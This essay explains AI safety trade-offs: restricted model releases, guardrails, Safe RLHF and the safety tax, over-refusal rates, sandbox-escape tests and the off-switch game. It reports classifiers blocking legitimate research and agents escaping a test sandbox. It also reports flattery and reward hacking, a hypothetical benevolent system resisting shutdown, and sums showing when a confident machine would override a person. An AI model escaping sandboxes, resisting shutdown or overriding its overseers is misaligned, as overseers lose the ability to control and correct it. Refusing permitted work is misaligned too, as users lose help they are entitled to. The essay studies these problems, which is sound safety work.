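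Participants started with mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, a fault that later versions may have corrected. The participants were also beginners at using the models, and those who used them more did no better. But the trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, who would have to find the materials and equip a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

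Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like, which is difficult to explain in words. The need for manual skill may therefore protect people from engineered viruses, somewhat as the scarcity of fissile material protects them from home-made nuclear bombs. The protection is weaker, though, because people can acquire the skill by practising.

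Hong and colleagues also suggest that experts may get more out of a model than novices, since they can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers. If so, trained biologists would lose the most from a filter. They include nearly everyone who might use the knowledge to make a vaccine, and the few with the skill to misuse it.

### Choosing who can use the model

Filtering doesn't help much with some abilities because they are too closely tied to ordinary usefulness. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to the model's strong general skill at coding and reasoning. Removing the model's ability to find flaws would risk ruining it as a programmer, because a programmer has to find flaws to fix them.

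Anthropic instead restricted who could use the model. It gave access to a group of large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million worth of free use, so that defenders could find and repair the flaws before attackers had models of similar ability. For the time being, everyone else could not use the model, even for work unrelated to security.

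In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best public model. Mythos Preview had also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the maintainers have since repaired it.

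Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the record on fixes is much weaker. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the company's count in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the company's newer figures nearly five months into the project. The table combines these with the total in Anthropic's May update.

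| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | Nearly five months into the project |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,545 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last entry has two numbers because Anthropic's detailed list shows 202 fixes and its dashboard shows 421. Either way, the maintainers had fixed fewer than one in six of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says this is because people have to confirm each flaw before reporting it, some fixes go unannounced, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down because they cannot keep up.

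Garrity also found that the model overrates the severity of flaws. It rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, whereas the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and found one real security flaw among them. Anthropic's own figures are more favourable. Of 1,752 serious-looking findings that people had checked by May, 90.6% were genuine, though only 62.4% proved to be serious. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, still considers AI tools very valuable for finding them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic asks people to trust claims whose details it won't release.

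The benefit of the restricted release also depends on what defenders could have done without it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and whose launch caused no catastrophe. According to Anthropic's own update, companies used its public model Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. For many organisations, the shortage of people to make repairs may matter more than which model finds the flaws. Mozilla's experience is the best evidence that Mythos Preview added something, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

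### Releasing the model without all its functions

OpenAI made a different choice with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety policy. OpenAI still planned to release it generally, but to reserve the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

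Ordinary subscribers were due to get GPT-6 Astra within days of its debut on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At launch they could use it for defensive work such as reviewing code for security, but not for creating exploits, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. The public therefore got far more of the benefit than it did with Mythos Preview, but the safeguards have to work against everyone who can open an account.

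Safeguards against misuse do not work perfectly. When OpenAI tried to trick its model Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. An attacker who is refused can try again. OpenAI also uses other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen conversations and a stricter limit for accounts it considers risky.

It is harder to know what defenders have gained from Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found two previously unknown flaws, which the company said it was disclosing to the maintainers. OpenAI also warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including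 defensive work.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had already run into this problem in July while investigating an attack on its systems by AI agents. To work out what had happened, its staff had to show a model large numbers of real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Guardrails had not hindered the attacker in this way. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but it does not conclude that companies should drop their safeguards.

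A list of trusted users could solve the problem for those on it. But it can't include everyone who will need to defend a computer, and many of them won't know they need access until an attack has begun. On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single list with three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the tier that fits their work. The tiers should shut out fewer defenders, but each new user might misuse the model or have an account stolen.

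### How long does a restriction last?

A restriction on one company's model works only until somebody releases a similar model without one. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has tried to measure this delay. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

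If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against that inference because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and its rivals may take longer to catch up. There is some evidence that they will. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, which set a new record for open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did nothing to stop the testers from using it for attacks.

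The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted model finds 10,000 serious flaws at once, that maintainers fix 100 a week, and that attackers get an equally good model after 26 weeks. By then the maintainers have fixed 2,600 flaws, and 7,400 are still open. Another three months of restriction would allow 1,300 more repairs. Doubling the rate of repair from the start would allow 2,600 more. A model that was better at finding flaws would not increase repairs, because the maintainers already know of more flaws than they can fix.

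The restricted release of the same model also carries a risk. When maintainers publish a repair, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, and users who have not yet updated become easier to attack. Anthropic acknowledges that this interim period, when flaws are found quickly but repaired slowly, brings new dangers. It still expects software to become much safer in the end, which is plausible if repair speeds up.

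### Withholding autonomy

Without any human steering, Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws Anthropic first described. This independence is useful to a defender, but it also makes an uncontrolled model dangerous. To address this danger, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues propose separating intelligence from independence in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it.

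The proposed system has two parts. One develops theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to account for uncertainty, so that the system gives a probability instead of a confident guess. It would have no goals of its own and would not carry out plans. A researcher could ask which of several drugs was most likely to work, then decide for herself what to test.

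This would remove the danger that a system pursues a goal its users never intended and deceives them along the way. It would do little about a malicious user, who could also ask good questions and act on the answers. The vaccine system in the earlier example might be no safer as a Scientist AI, because a person starts the outbreak in that example. Bengio and colleagues' proposal therefore complements filtering and restricted access, which work mainly against malicious users.

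The obvious objection is that users pay for agents. Suppose a Scientist AI suggests a software repair in one minute, and a programmer then spends an hour applying and testing it. An agent does the whole job while she does something else, and she spends five minutes checking the result. Over 1,000 repairs, the agent saves her more than 900 hours. A company that sold only the Scientist AI would have to persuade customers to give up those hours to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people. Many customers would switch to competitors unless those competitors faced the same limit.

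People other than customers might also undo the restriction. Anyone with access to a good enough question-answering system could write a simple program that asks it what to do next, carries out the answer, and asks again. Together they would form an agent of sorts, though perhaps a clumsy one. The system would then remain non-autonomous only as long as the developer could control how people used it, and the developer of an open-weight Scientist AI would have no such control.

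The commercial objection is weaker where people have to check the agent's work, because some of its speed is wasted. In Project Glasswing, for example, the model found flaws far faster than people could confirm and repair them. A system that explained clearly whether a reported flaw was real, and how certain that judgment was, might be more useful to an overworked maintainer than an agent that found 1,000 more flaws. But an agent that wrote and tested reliable repairs would probably be more useful than either.

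Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would do harm and block the action if the estimate was too high. Users would keep their agents and give up only the blocked actions. OpenAI already does something similar with Astra, using classifiers instead of a Scientist AI. The classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop what looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the task continues.

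The rarer harmful actions are, the more harmless ones a guardrail blocks for each harmful one it stops. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 harmless actions, about 100 for every harmful one. If a person spends a minute reviewing each blocked action, the reviews take about 168 hours, and one harmful action still gets through. A laxer guardrail would reduce the review time but let more harmful actions through. That might be acceptable when the worst action deletes a file, but not when it could start an outbreak.

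## Does training a model to be harmless make it less helpful?

A guardrail checks a model's actions from outside. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Like a guardrail, this training can fail in two ways. The model may help with something dangerous, or it may refuse something harmless.

### How preferences train a model

A chat model starts as a program that predicts the next word in a vast body of text. This makes it fluent, but it will continue a request for bomb instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

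1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. People choose the answer they prefer.
3. A second model, the preference model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers that people chose.
4. The chat model answers many more requests, and the training adjusts its weights so that its answers score higher.

If one answer scores s points more than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This is 50% for equal scores and 88% for a two-point lead.

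Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) described a method in which people compared responses for helpfulness and an AI model compared them for harmlessness.

For most requests, such as one for a recipe, the most helpful answer is also harmless. But in *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal that mentions the legal consequences, but also more harmful. Someone who has to pick the better answer overall must decide whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more.

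### The conflict in 2022

Anthropic measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two answers. Others tried to provoke it and chose the more harmful answer, so that the researchers would know what to train against. A preference model trained on only one set of comparisons did much worse than chance on the other, because it had in effect learned the opposite of what the other test required.

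Training on both sets helped, but some early models became so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because harmlessness was easier to learn. A model can score well on harmful requests by recognising them and saying that it can't answer, whereas helpfulness takes a different skill for each request. The data also contributed, because the crowdworkers had picked out the worst answers. The model therefore never saw a good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explained the danger and tried to talk the user out of it. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on more requests for help.

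The conflict was also weaker in larger models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training the preference models, the smallest one, with 13 million weights, became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion, became only 1.5% less accurate. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones. If so, part of the conflict came from models misjudging requests rather than from opposition between the two aims.

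### Putting a price on harm

In that experiment, the researchers chose the weight on harmlessness beforehand. Dai and colleagues instead chose a limit on harm and let training determine the weight. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately made the workers more consistent. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

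One model then learned to score helpfulness, which the researchers call the reward (R), and another learned to score harm, which they call the cost (C). The chat model's training has to solve this problem:

Maximise E[R], subject to E[C] ≤ d.

E[ ] means the average over all requests and answers, and d is the limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the training turns this into a single quantity to maximise:

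E[R − λ(C − d)]

The multiplier λ (lambda) is the weight that training gives to harm. One training step improves the model using the current weight. The next step raises the weight if the average harm is above the limit and lowers it if the average is below.

In an invented example, a user asks about a dangerous chemical reaction. A full answer has a helpfulness of 8 and a harm of 3. A partial answer, which explains the hazard but leaves out the quantities, has a helpfulness of 6 and a harm of 0.5. A refusal has a helpfulness of 1 and no harm. The table shows each answer's score, which is its helpfulness minus its harm multiplied by the penalty weight. The scores leave out the limit on harm, which would add the same amount to all three.

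| Price of harm | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 1 | Full |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Partial |
| 12 | −28 | 0 | 1 | Refusal |

The full answer is best at any price below 0.8, and the refusal is best at any price above 10.

Safe RLHF therefore uses both senses of "safe". Its limit on harm is a threshold, and a model that exceeds it fails however helpful it is. But the limit applies only to average harm, so a model that stays within it can still accept more harm in a single answer in exchange for more helpfulness. Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter rule that required every answer to meet the limit, but replaced it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that.

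Here too, an average can hide a rare but very harmful answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that even average harm stays within the limit, and offers a method that does so with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method that limits the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. This deals with rare, severe answers more directly, but only if the model that scores harm can recognise them. The combined version of that model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe.

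### Moving the whole curve

A developer can train the same model several times, giving harmlessness a different fixed weight relative to helpfulness each time. Plotting each version's helpfulness against its harmlessness produces a trade-off curve. Changing the weight only moves the model along this curve. Better data, a better method or a larger model can shift the whole curve, making the model more helpful without making it less harmless, or the reverse.

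Dai and colleagues traced such a curve with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a weight that adjusted during training. This is a little surprising because, in theory, the right fixed weight should produce much the same model. The adjustable weight may have done better because it can fall once the model is harmless enough, before the model learns to refuse too much. Its advantage may also be smaller than it looks, since the researchers tried only seven fixed weights and relied on GPT-4 to compare the answers.

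Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the model more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale. On the usual version of that scale, a gain of that size means people would prefer the new model's answers about 89% of the time.

So harmlessness and helpfulness can improve together, but this was easier with Alpaca-7B because it had plenty of room to improve at both. It was a small model that had never had preference training and gave harmful answers more than half the time. A developer whose model is already good at both may have to choose between them.

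### Partial answers instead of refusals

Another way to move the curve is to give the model better answers to choose from. Without the partial answer in the table, the model would switch straight from the full answer to a refusal once the penalty for harm passed about 2.3, losing nearly all the helpfulness to avoid the harm.

OpenAI adopted partial answers for GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier models learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse, which works badly for dual-use questions because a student and an attacker may use the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. The reward falls in proportion to the severity of the harm in an answer and rises with both direct and indirect help. If someone asks which cleaning products react dangerously, the model can say which ones to keep apart and what to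 do after breathing the fumes, without explaining how to produce more gas.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer on dual-use requests than o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse, and also much more helpful. GPT-5's failures were also less severe, which lowers the risk even if the number of failures stays the same. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, but OpenAI found similar improvements in controlled experiments. An attacker could still ask for several partial answers and combine them, and training that scores one answer at a time might not prevent this.

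Even a partial answer to some requests reveals too much. *ALTSTEER* (2026) therefore keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering a constructive alternative, much as Bai and colleagues had hoped to.

### The safety tax

Safety training might make a model refuse requests needlessly, and it might also make the model worse at tasks unrelated to harm, such as mathematics. Researchers call this loss of ability the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tax is the model's reasoning performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards, or zero if performance did not fall.

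*Safety Tax* (2025) found a large trade-off between safety and reasoning ability. Training models to reason had made them less safe, so the researchers trained them again on examples of safe behaviour. When these examples were direct refusals, the models became safer, but their accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.16 points for DeepSeek32B and 14.64 for LIMO. A second set of examples, SafeChain, came from a model related to DeepSeek32B. The researchers suspected that these more familiar examples would do less damage to DeepSeek32B's reasoning, but they also reduced its harmful answers by less than the refusals did.

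Bai and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Their small models got worse at most tests after preference training, but the models with 13 and 52 billion weights got better. They could also add training in summarising without any loss. These results are compatible because the two groups trained different models in different ways. Bai and colleagues started with raw language models, which had a lot to gain from learning to follow instructions, and trained them to be helpful and harmless together. *Safety Tax* started with models that already reasoned well, then trained them for safety separately. Including some reasoning problems in that safety training might reduce the loss.

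Later work has reduced the loss of capability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model is trained for safety. *SAVeR²* gives the model safety problems of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods help but still leave a slight loss. The survey also defines the loss as inevitable, which is too strong because Bai and colleagues found gains in larger models.

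### How often do models refuse in 2026?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, so researchers also count refusals of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two tests that do this, XSTest and OR-Bench, whose questions are harmless but contain alarming words. For instance, a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process should get an answer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) shows a model refusing a harmless translation request. In another of its examples, a model follows a user's instructions in a language lesson and then refuses a safe request.

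Anthropic's system cards, which report tests of its models, include how often a model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, but it refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

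*Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports the opposite change in April 2026. The model refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, down from 0.71% for Opus 4.6, but its harmless response rate also fell, from 99.27% to 97.84%. Nearly all of this drop came from questions about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. On other subjects it refused less without becoming noticeably more harmful, so the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness seems to have improved there.

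Later models in 2026 show both kinds of change. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It reported that Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and some of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, rarely refused harmless requests but gave harmful answers slightly more often than Opus 5, again mainly about illegal substances.

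These low rates of needless refusal leave out the classifiers that block requests to some models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, it set the classifiers cautiously. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that one group of outside testers had about 35% of their long tasks refused, and that another had nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity refused. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered in place of Fable 5, so these users still got help, though from a less capable model.

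The classifiers have since improved. Anthropic made fewer mistaken blocks with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at its launch, though it still accepted some in exchange for a wider safety margin. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, the model has become more helpful without becoming less safe. But if the new classifiers also let more attacks through, Anthropic has partly traded safety for helpfulness.

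### Is a refusal a safe mistake?

In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness "is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of too much caution are as real as the risks of harm. It wants Claude to weigh possible harms against the educational, creative, economic and emotional value of an answer, and against the indirect benefit to Anthropic itself. That last benefit is a reason to be a little wary of the company's view that its product should refuse less.

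The argument is still a good one. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous may have a child who has just swallowed some. People who are refused may also turn to a model with fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face's staff did when they used an open-weight model during an attack on their systems.

An answer that helps someone cause a catastrophe is a far worse error than an unhelpful one, though an error rate counts each as one mistake. Most people who get a needless refusal can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but nobody can undo a disease outbreak that a model's answer helped start.

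The figures for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 show what is at stake. Suppose a million requests arrive, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the test rates apply to them. Opus 4.6 gives about 7 harmful answers and refuses about 7,100 harmless requests. Mythos Preview gives about 22 harmful answers and refuses about 600 harmless requests. It therefore avoids roughly 450 needless refusals for each extra harmful answer. (Real users would probably see fewer refusals, because developers tend to choose sensitive subjects for these tests.)

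If each refusal wastes five minutes, 450 of them waste about 38 hours. That is a lot of time to lose for the sake of blocking an answer available in any library, but it would be very little if the refusals blocked serious help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses "safe" in the balancing sense for most requests and in something like the threshold sense for the worst ones. It mostly asks Claude to use judgement, but it also sets a few hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. Claude is not supposed to weigh such help against its benefits. The document explains that clear rules are more predictable and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly, but that they also have drawbacks.

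This combination is sensible, but the limit still makes the model less helpful. Refusing the very few people who want help with a biological weapon loses nothing of value. But to be confident of stopping them, Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security. Some of the people who get a weaker model as a result may be working on vaccines, and a needless refusal could set them back by more than five minutes. To avoid this, organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

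### From answers to actions

Developers have greatly reduced the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness in conversation since 2022. On ordinary subjects, models now rarely refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, and the remaining conflict is mostly in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. But an agent that works for hours on its own can do harm in ways that refusals don't prevent.

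An agent has no reason to refuse a legitimate request, but it may still choose a harmful way to carry it out. The text that a preference model scores may also not show the harm. A command that harmlessly deletes a folder of temporary files would be disastrous if the folder held a hospital's only patient records. Dai and colleagues trained their model only on single exchanges, and recognised that their method would need a new formulation even for longer conversations.

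Anthropic therefore tests agents separately. It put several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security gives the share in which each model used files or login details from outside the sandbox:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
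| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This behaviour became much rarer between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Over the same period, some measures of harmlessness in conversation got slightly worse, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thezvi thinks most of the scores are still very high and suspects that the model is often right when it loses points under the scoring rules. A model can therefore behave better as an agent while its scores in conversation decline, and presumably the reverse can happen too.

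As an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic normally applies, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious ones least often. Its scores in conversation were close to those of Opus 5 and gave little indication of this difference.

The sandbox results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often a model would escape in ordinary work, because the test was designed to tempt it to. The true rate may be much lower, since most real tasks don't require an escape. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

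## Does designing a system to benefit people make it safe?

A developer cannot test an agent in every situation it will meet, so it would help if the agent had a goal that led it to behave well in untested ones. Benefiting people is the obvious candidate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a way to build a machine with that goal. He thinks the machine must be unsure what people want, because a machine that is sure has a reason to resist correction.

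### When a measure stands in for benefit

A program can only maximise something it can calculate. Developers who want a system to benefit people therefore usually choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to rise with the benefit, such as clicks, ratings or hours of use.

Suppose a pupil who uses a tutoring app for h hours a day gains 4h − h² points on an exam, because long sessions eat into sleep and other study. She gains 3 points from one hour a day, 4 from two hours and none from four, and she loses 5 points if she uses it for five. The developer trains the app to maximise hours of use. If the app can hold pupils' attention for at most two hours, more use means more learning, and a trial would confirm that the measure works. A more capable version, trained for the same goal, that holds them for five hours is worse than no app.

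In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives the example of software that chooses what people see on social media. It typically maximises clicks, which it can do by learning what users like, but also by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell raises the possibility that this is contributing to political extremism. Ratings have a similar weakness, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

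In a more extreme case of Russell's, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test drugs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that simple systems exploit badly chosen rewards. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible put a bucket over its head. But he argues that language models understand what a request leaves out. When he put the cancer case to GPT-4o, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons.

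This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that an advanced system would take its instructions far too literally. It does less to solve the proxy problem, because understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. A tutoring app rewarded for hours of use would still earn its reward for the fifth hour, even if its model could explain why children need sleep.

### Why a kind goal can be a reason to resist

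Even a machine with exactly the right goal can do nothing for people while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money and computing power are also useful for almost any purpose. Nick Bostrom generalises the point in his instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

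The vaccine system from the earlier example shows how this could apply to a benevolent goal. The regulator wants to switch the system off because its risk of an outbreak exceeds the limit. If the system's goal is to save as many lives as possible, it will calculate that a year's shutdown would result in 100 deaths and prevent an average of 50. That goal then gives it a reason to keep the regulator away from the switch. A machine that aims to be safe in the balancing sense can therefore have a motive to resist people who enforce a threshold.

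In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that most goals favour a machine staying switched on. In their model, which Thorstad sets out in detail, a machine moves between states that each carry a reward. It can never leave the off state, but while it stays on it can still reach several others. They shuffled the rewards among the states. If the machine could end up in any of ten states, one of which is the off state, a random shuffle gives the off state the highest reward only a tenth of the time.

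Thorstad objects that we can learn little from a shuffle about what a particular machine will do, because a machine acts on the rewards it has. Developers also do not draw goals at random. He illustrates the weakness of counting states with Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states in which the machine does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there and never leaving. Either developers could neutralise dangerous machines by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible machine would treat being there as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

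Thorstad's other main objection is that an aim can be useful without being worth pursuing by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he does not rob banks, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe therefore has to show that machines would want power so much that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

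In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, since one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument is therefore of little use for predicting how an ordinary assistant will behave, but more useful for the systems whose failure would be hardest to reverse.

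Thorstad's point about robbing banks should reassure people about some benevolent machines. A machine that values fairness and people's authority over it, as well as the number of lives saved, has a reason to accept a shutdown. But concern for others isn't enough, since that concern is why the vaccine system resists the regulator. A benevolent machine would also have to respect a decision that it expected to lead to deaths.

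### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes replacing the fixed goal. The machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, but it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from how people behave. A click would then be merely evidence that someone liked an article. Reaching for the off switch would also be evidence, since the person doing it probably has a reason.

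Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, turned this idea into a simple game. A machine is considering an action that may help or harm a person. It can act without letting her intervene, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to approve it or switch the machine off. The machine tries to maximise the value to her, but only she knows what that value is.

A two-outcome version, similar to one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose the machine thinks that the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. The expected values are:

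- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because she stops the action only when it would hurt her. Nobody has to program the machine to be obedient. In general, if U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of that value, the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

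Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. So even a machine that assigns a 99% probability to the action being good does slightly better by asking.

### What happens when the person makes mistakes

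Now let the person err with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She approves a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time, because the machine is so uncertain that even a poor judge is useful.

A more confident machine will override people who err much less often. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9 and the bad one 0.1, acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7, and deferring to someone who errs with probability e is worth 9 − 11e. The machine therefore overrides anyone who errs more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%.

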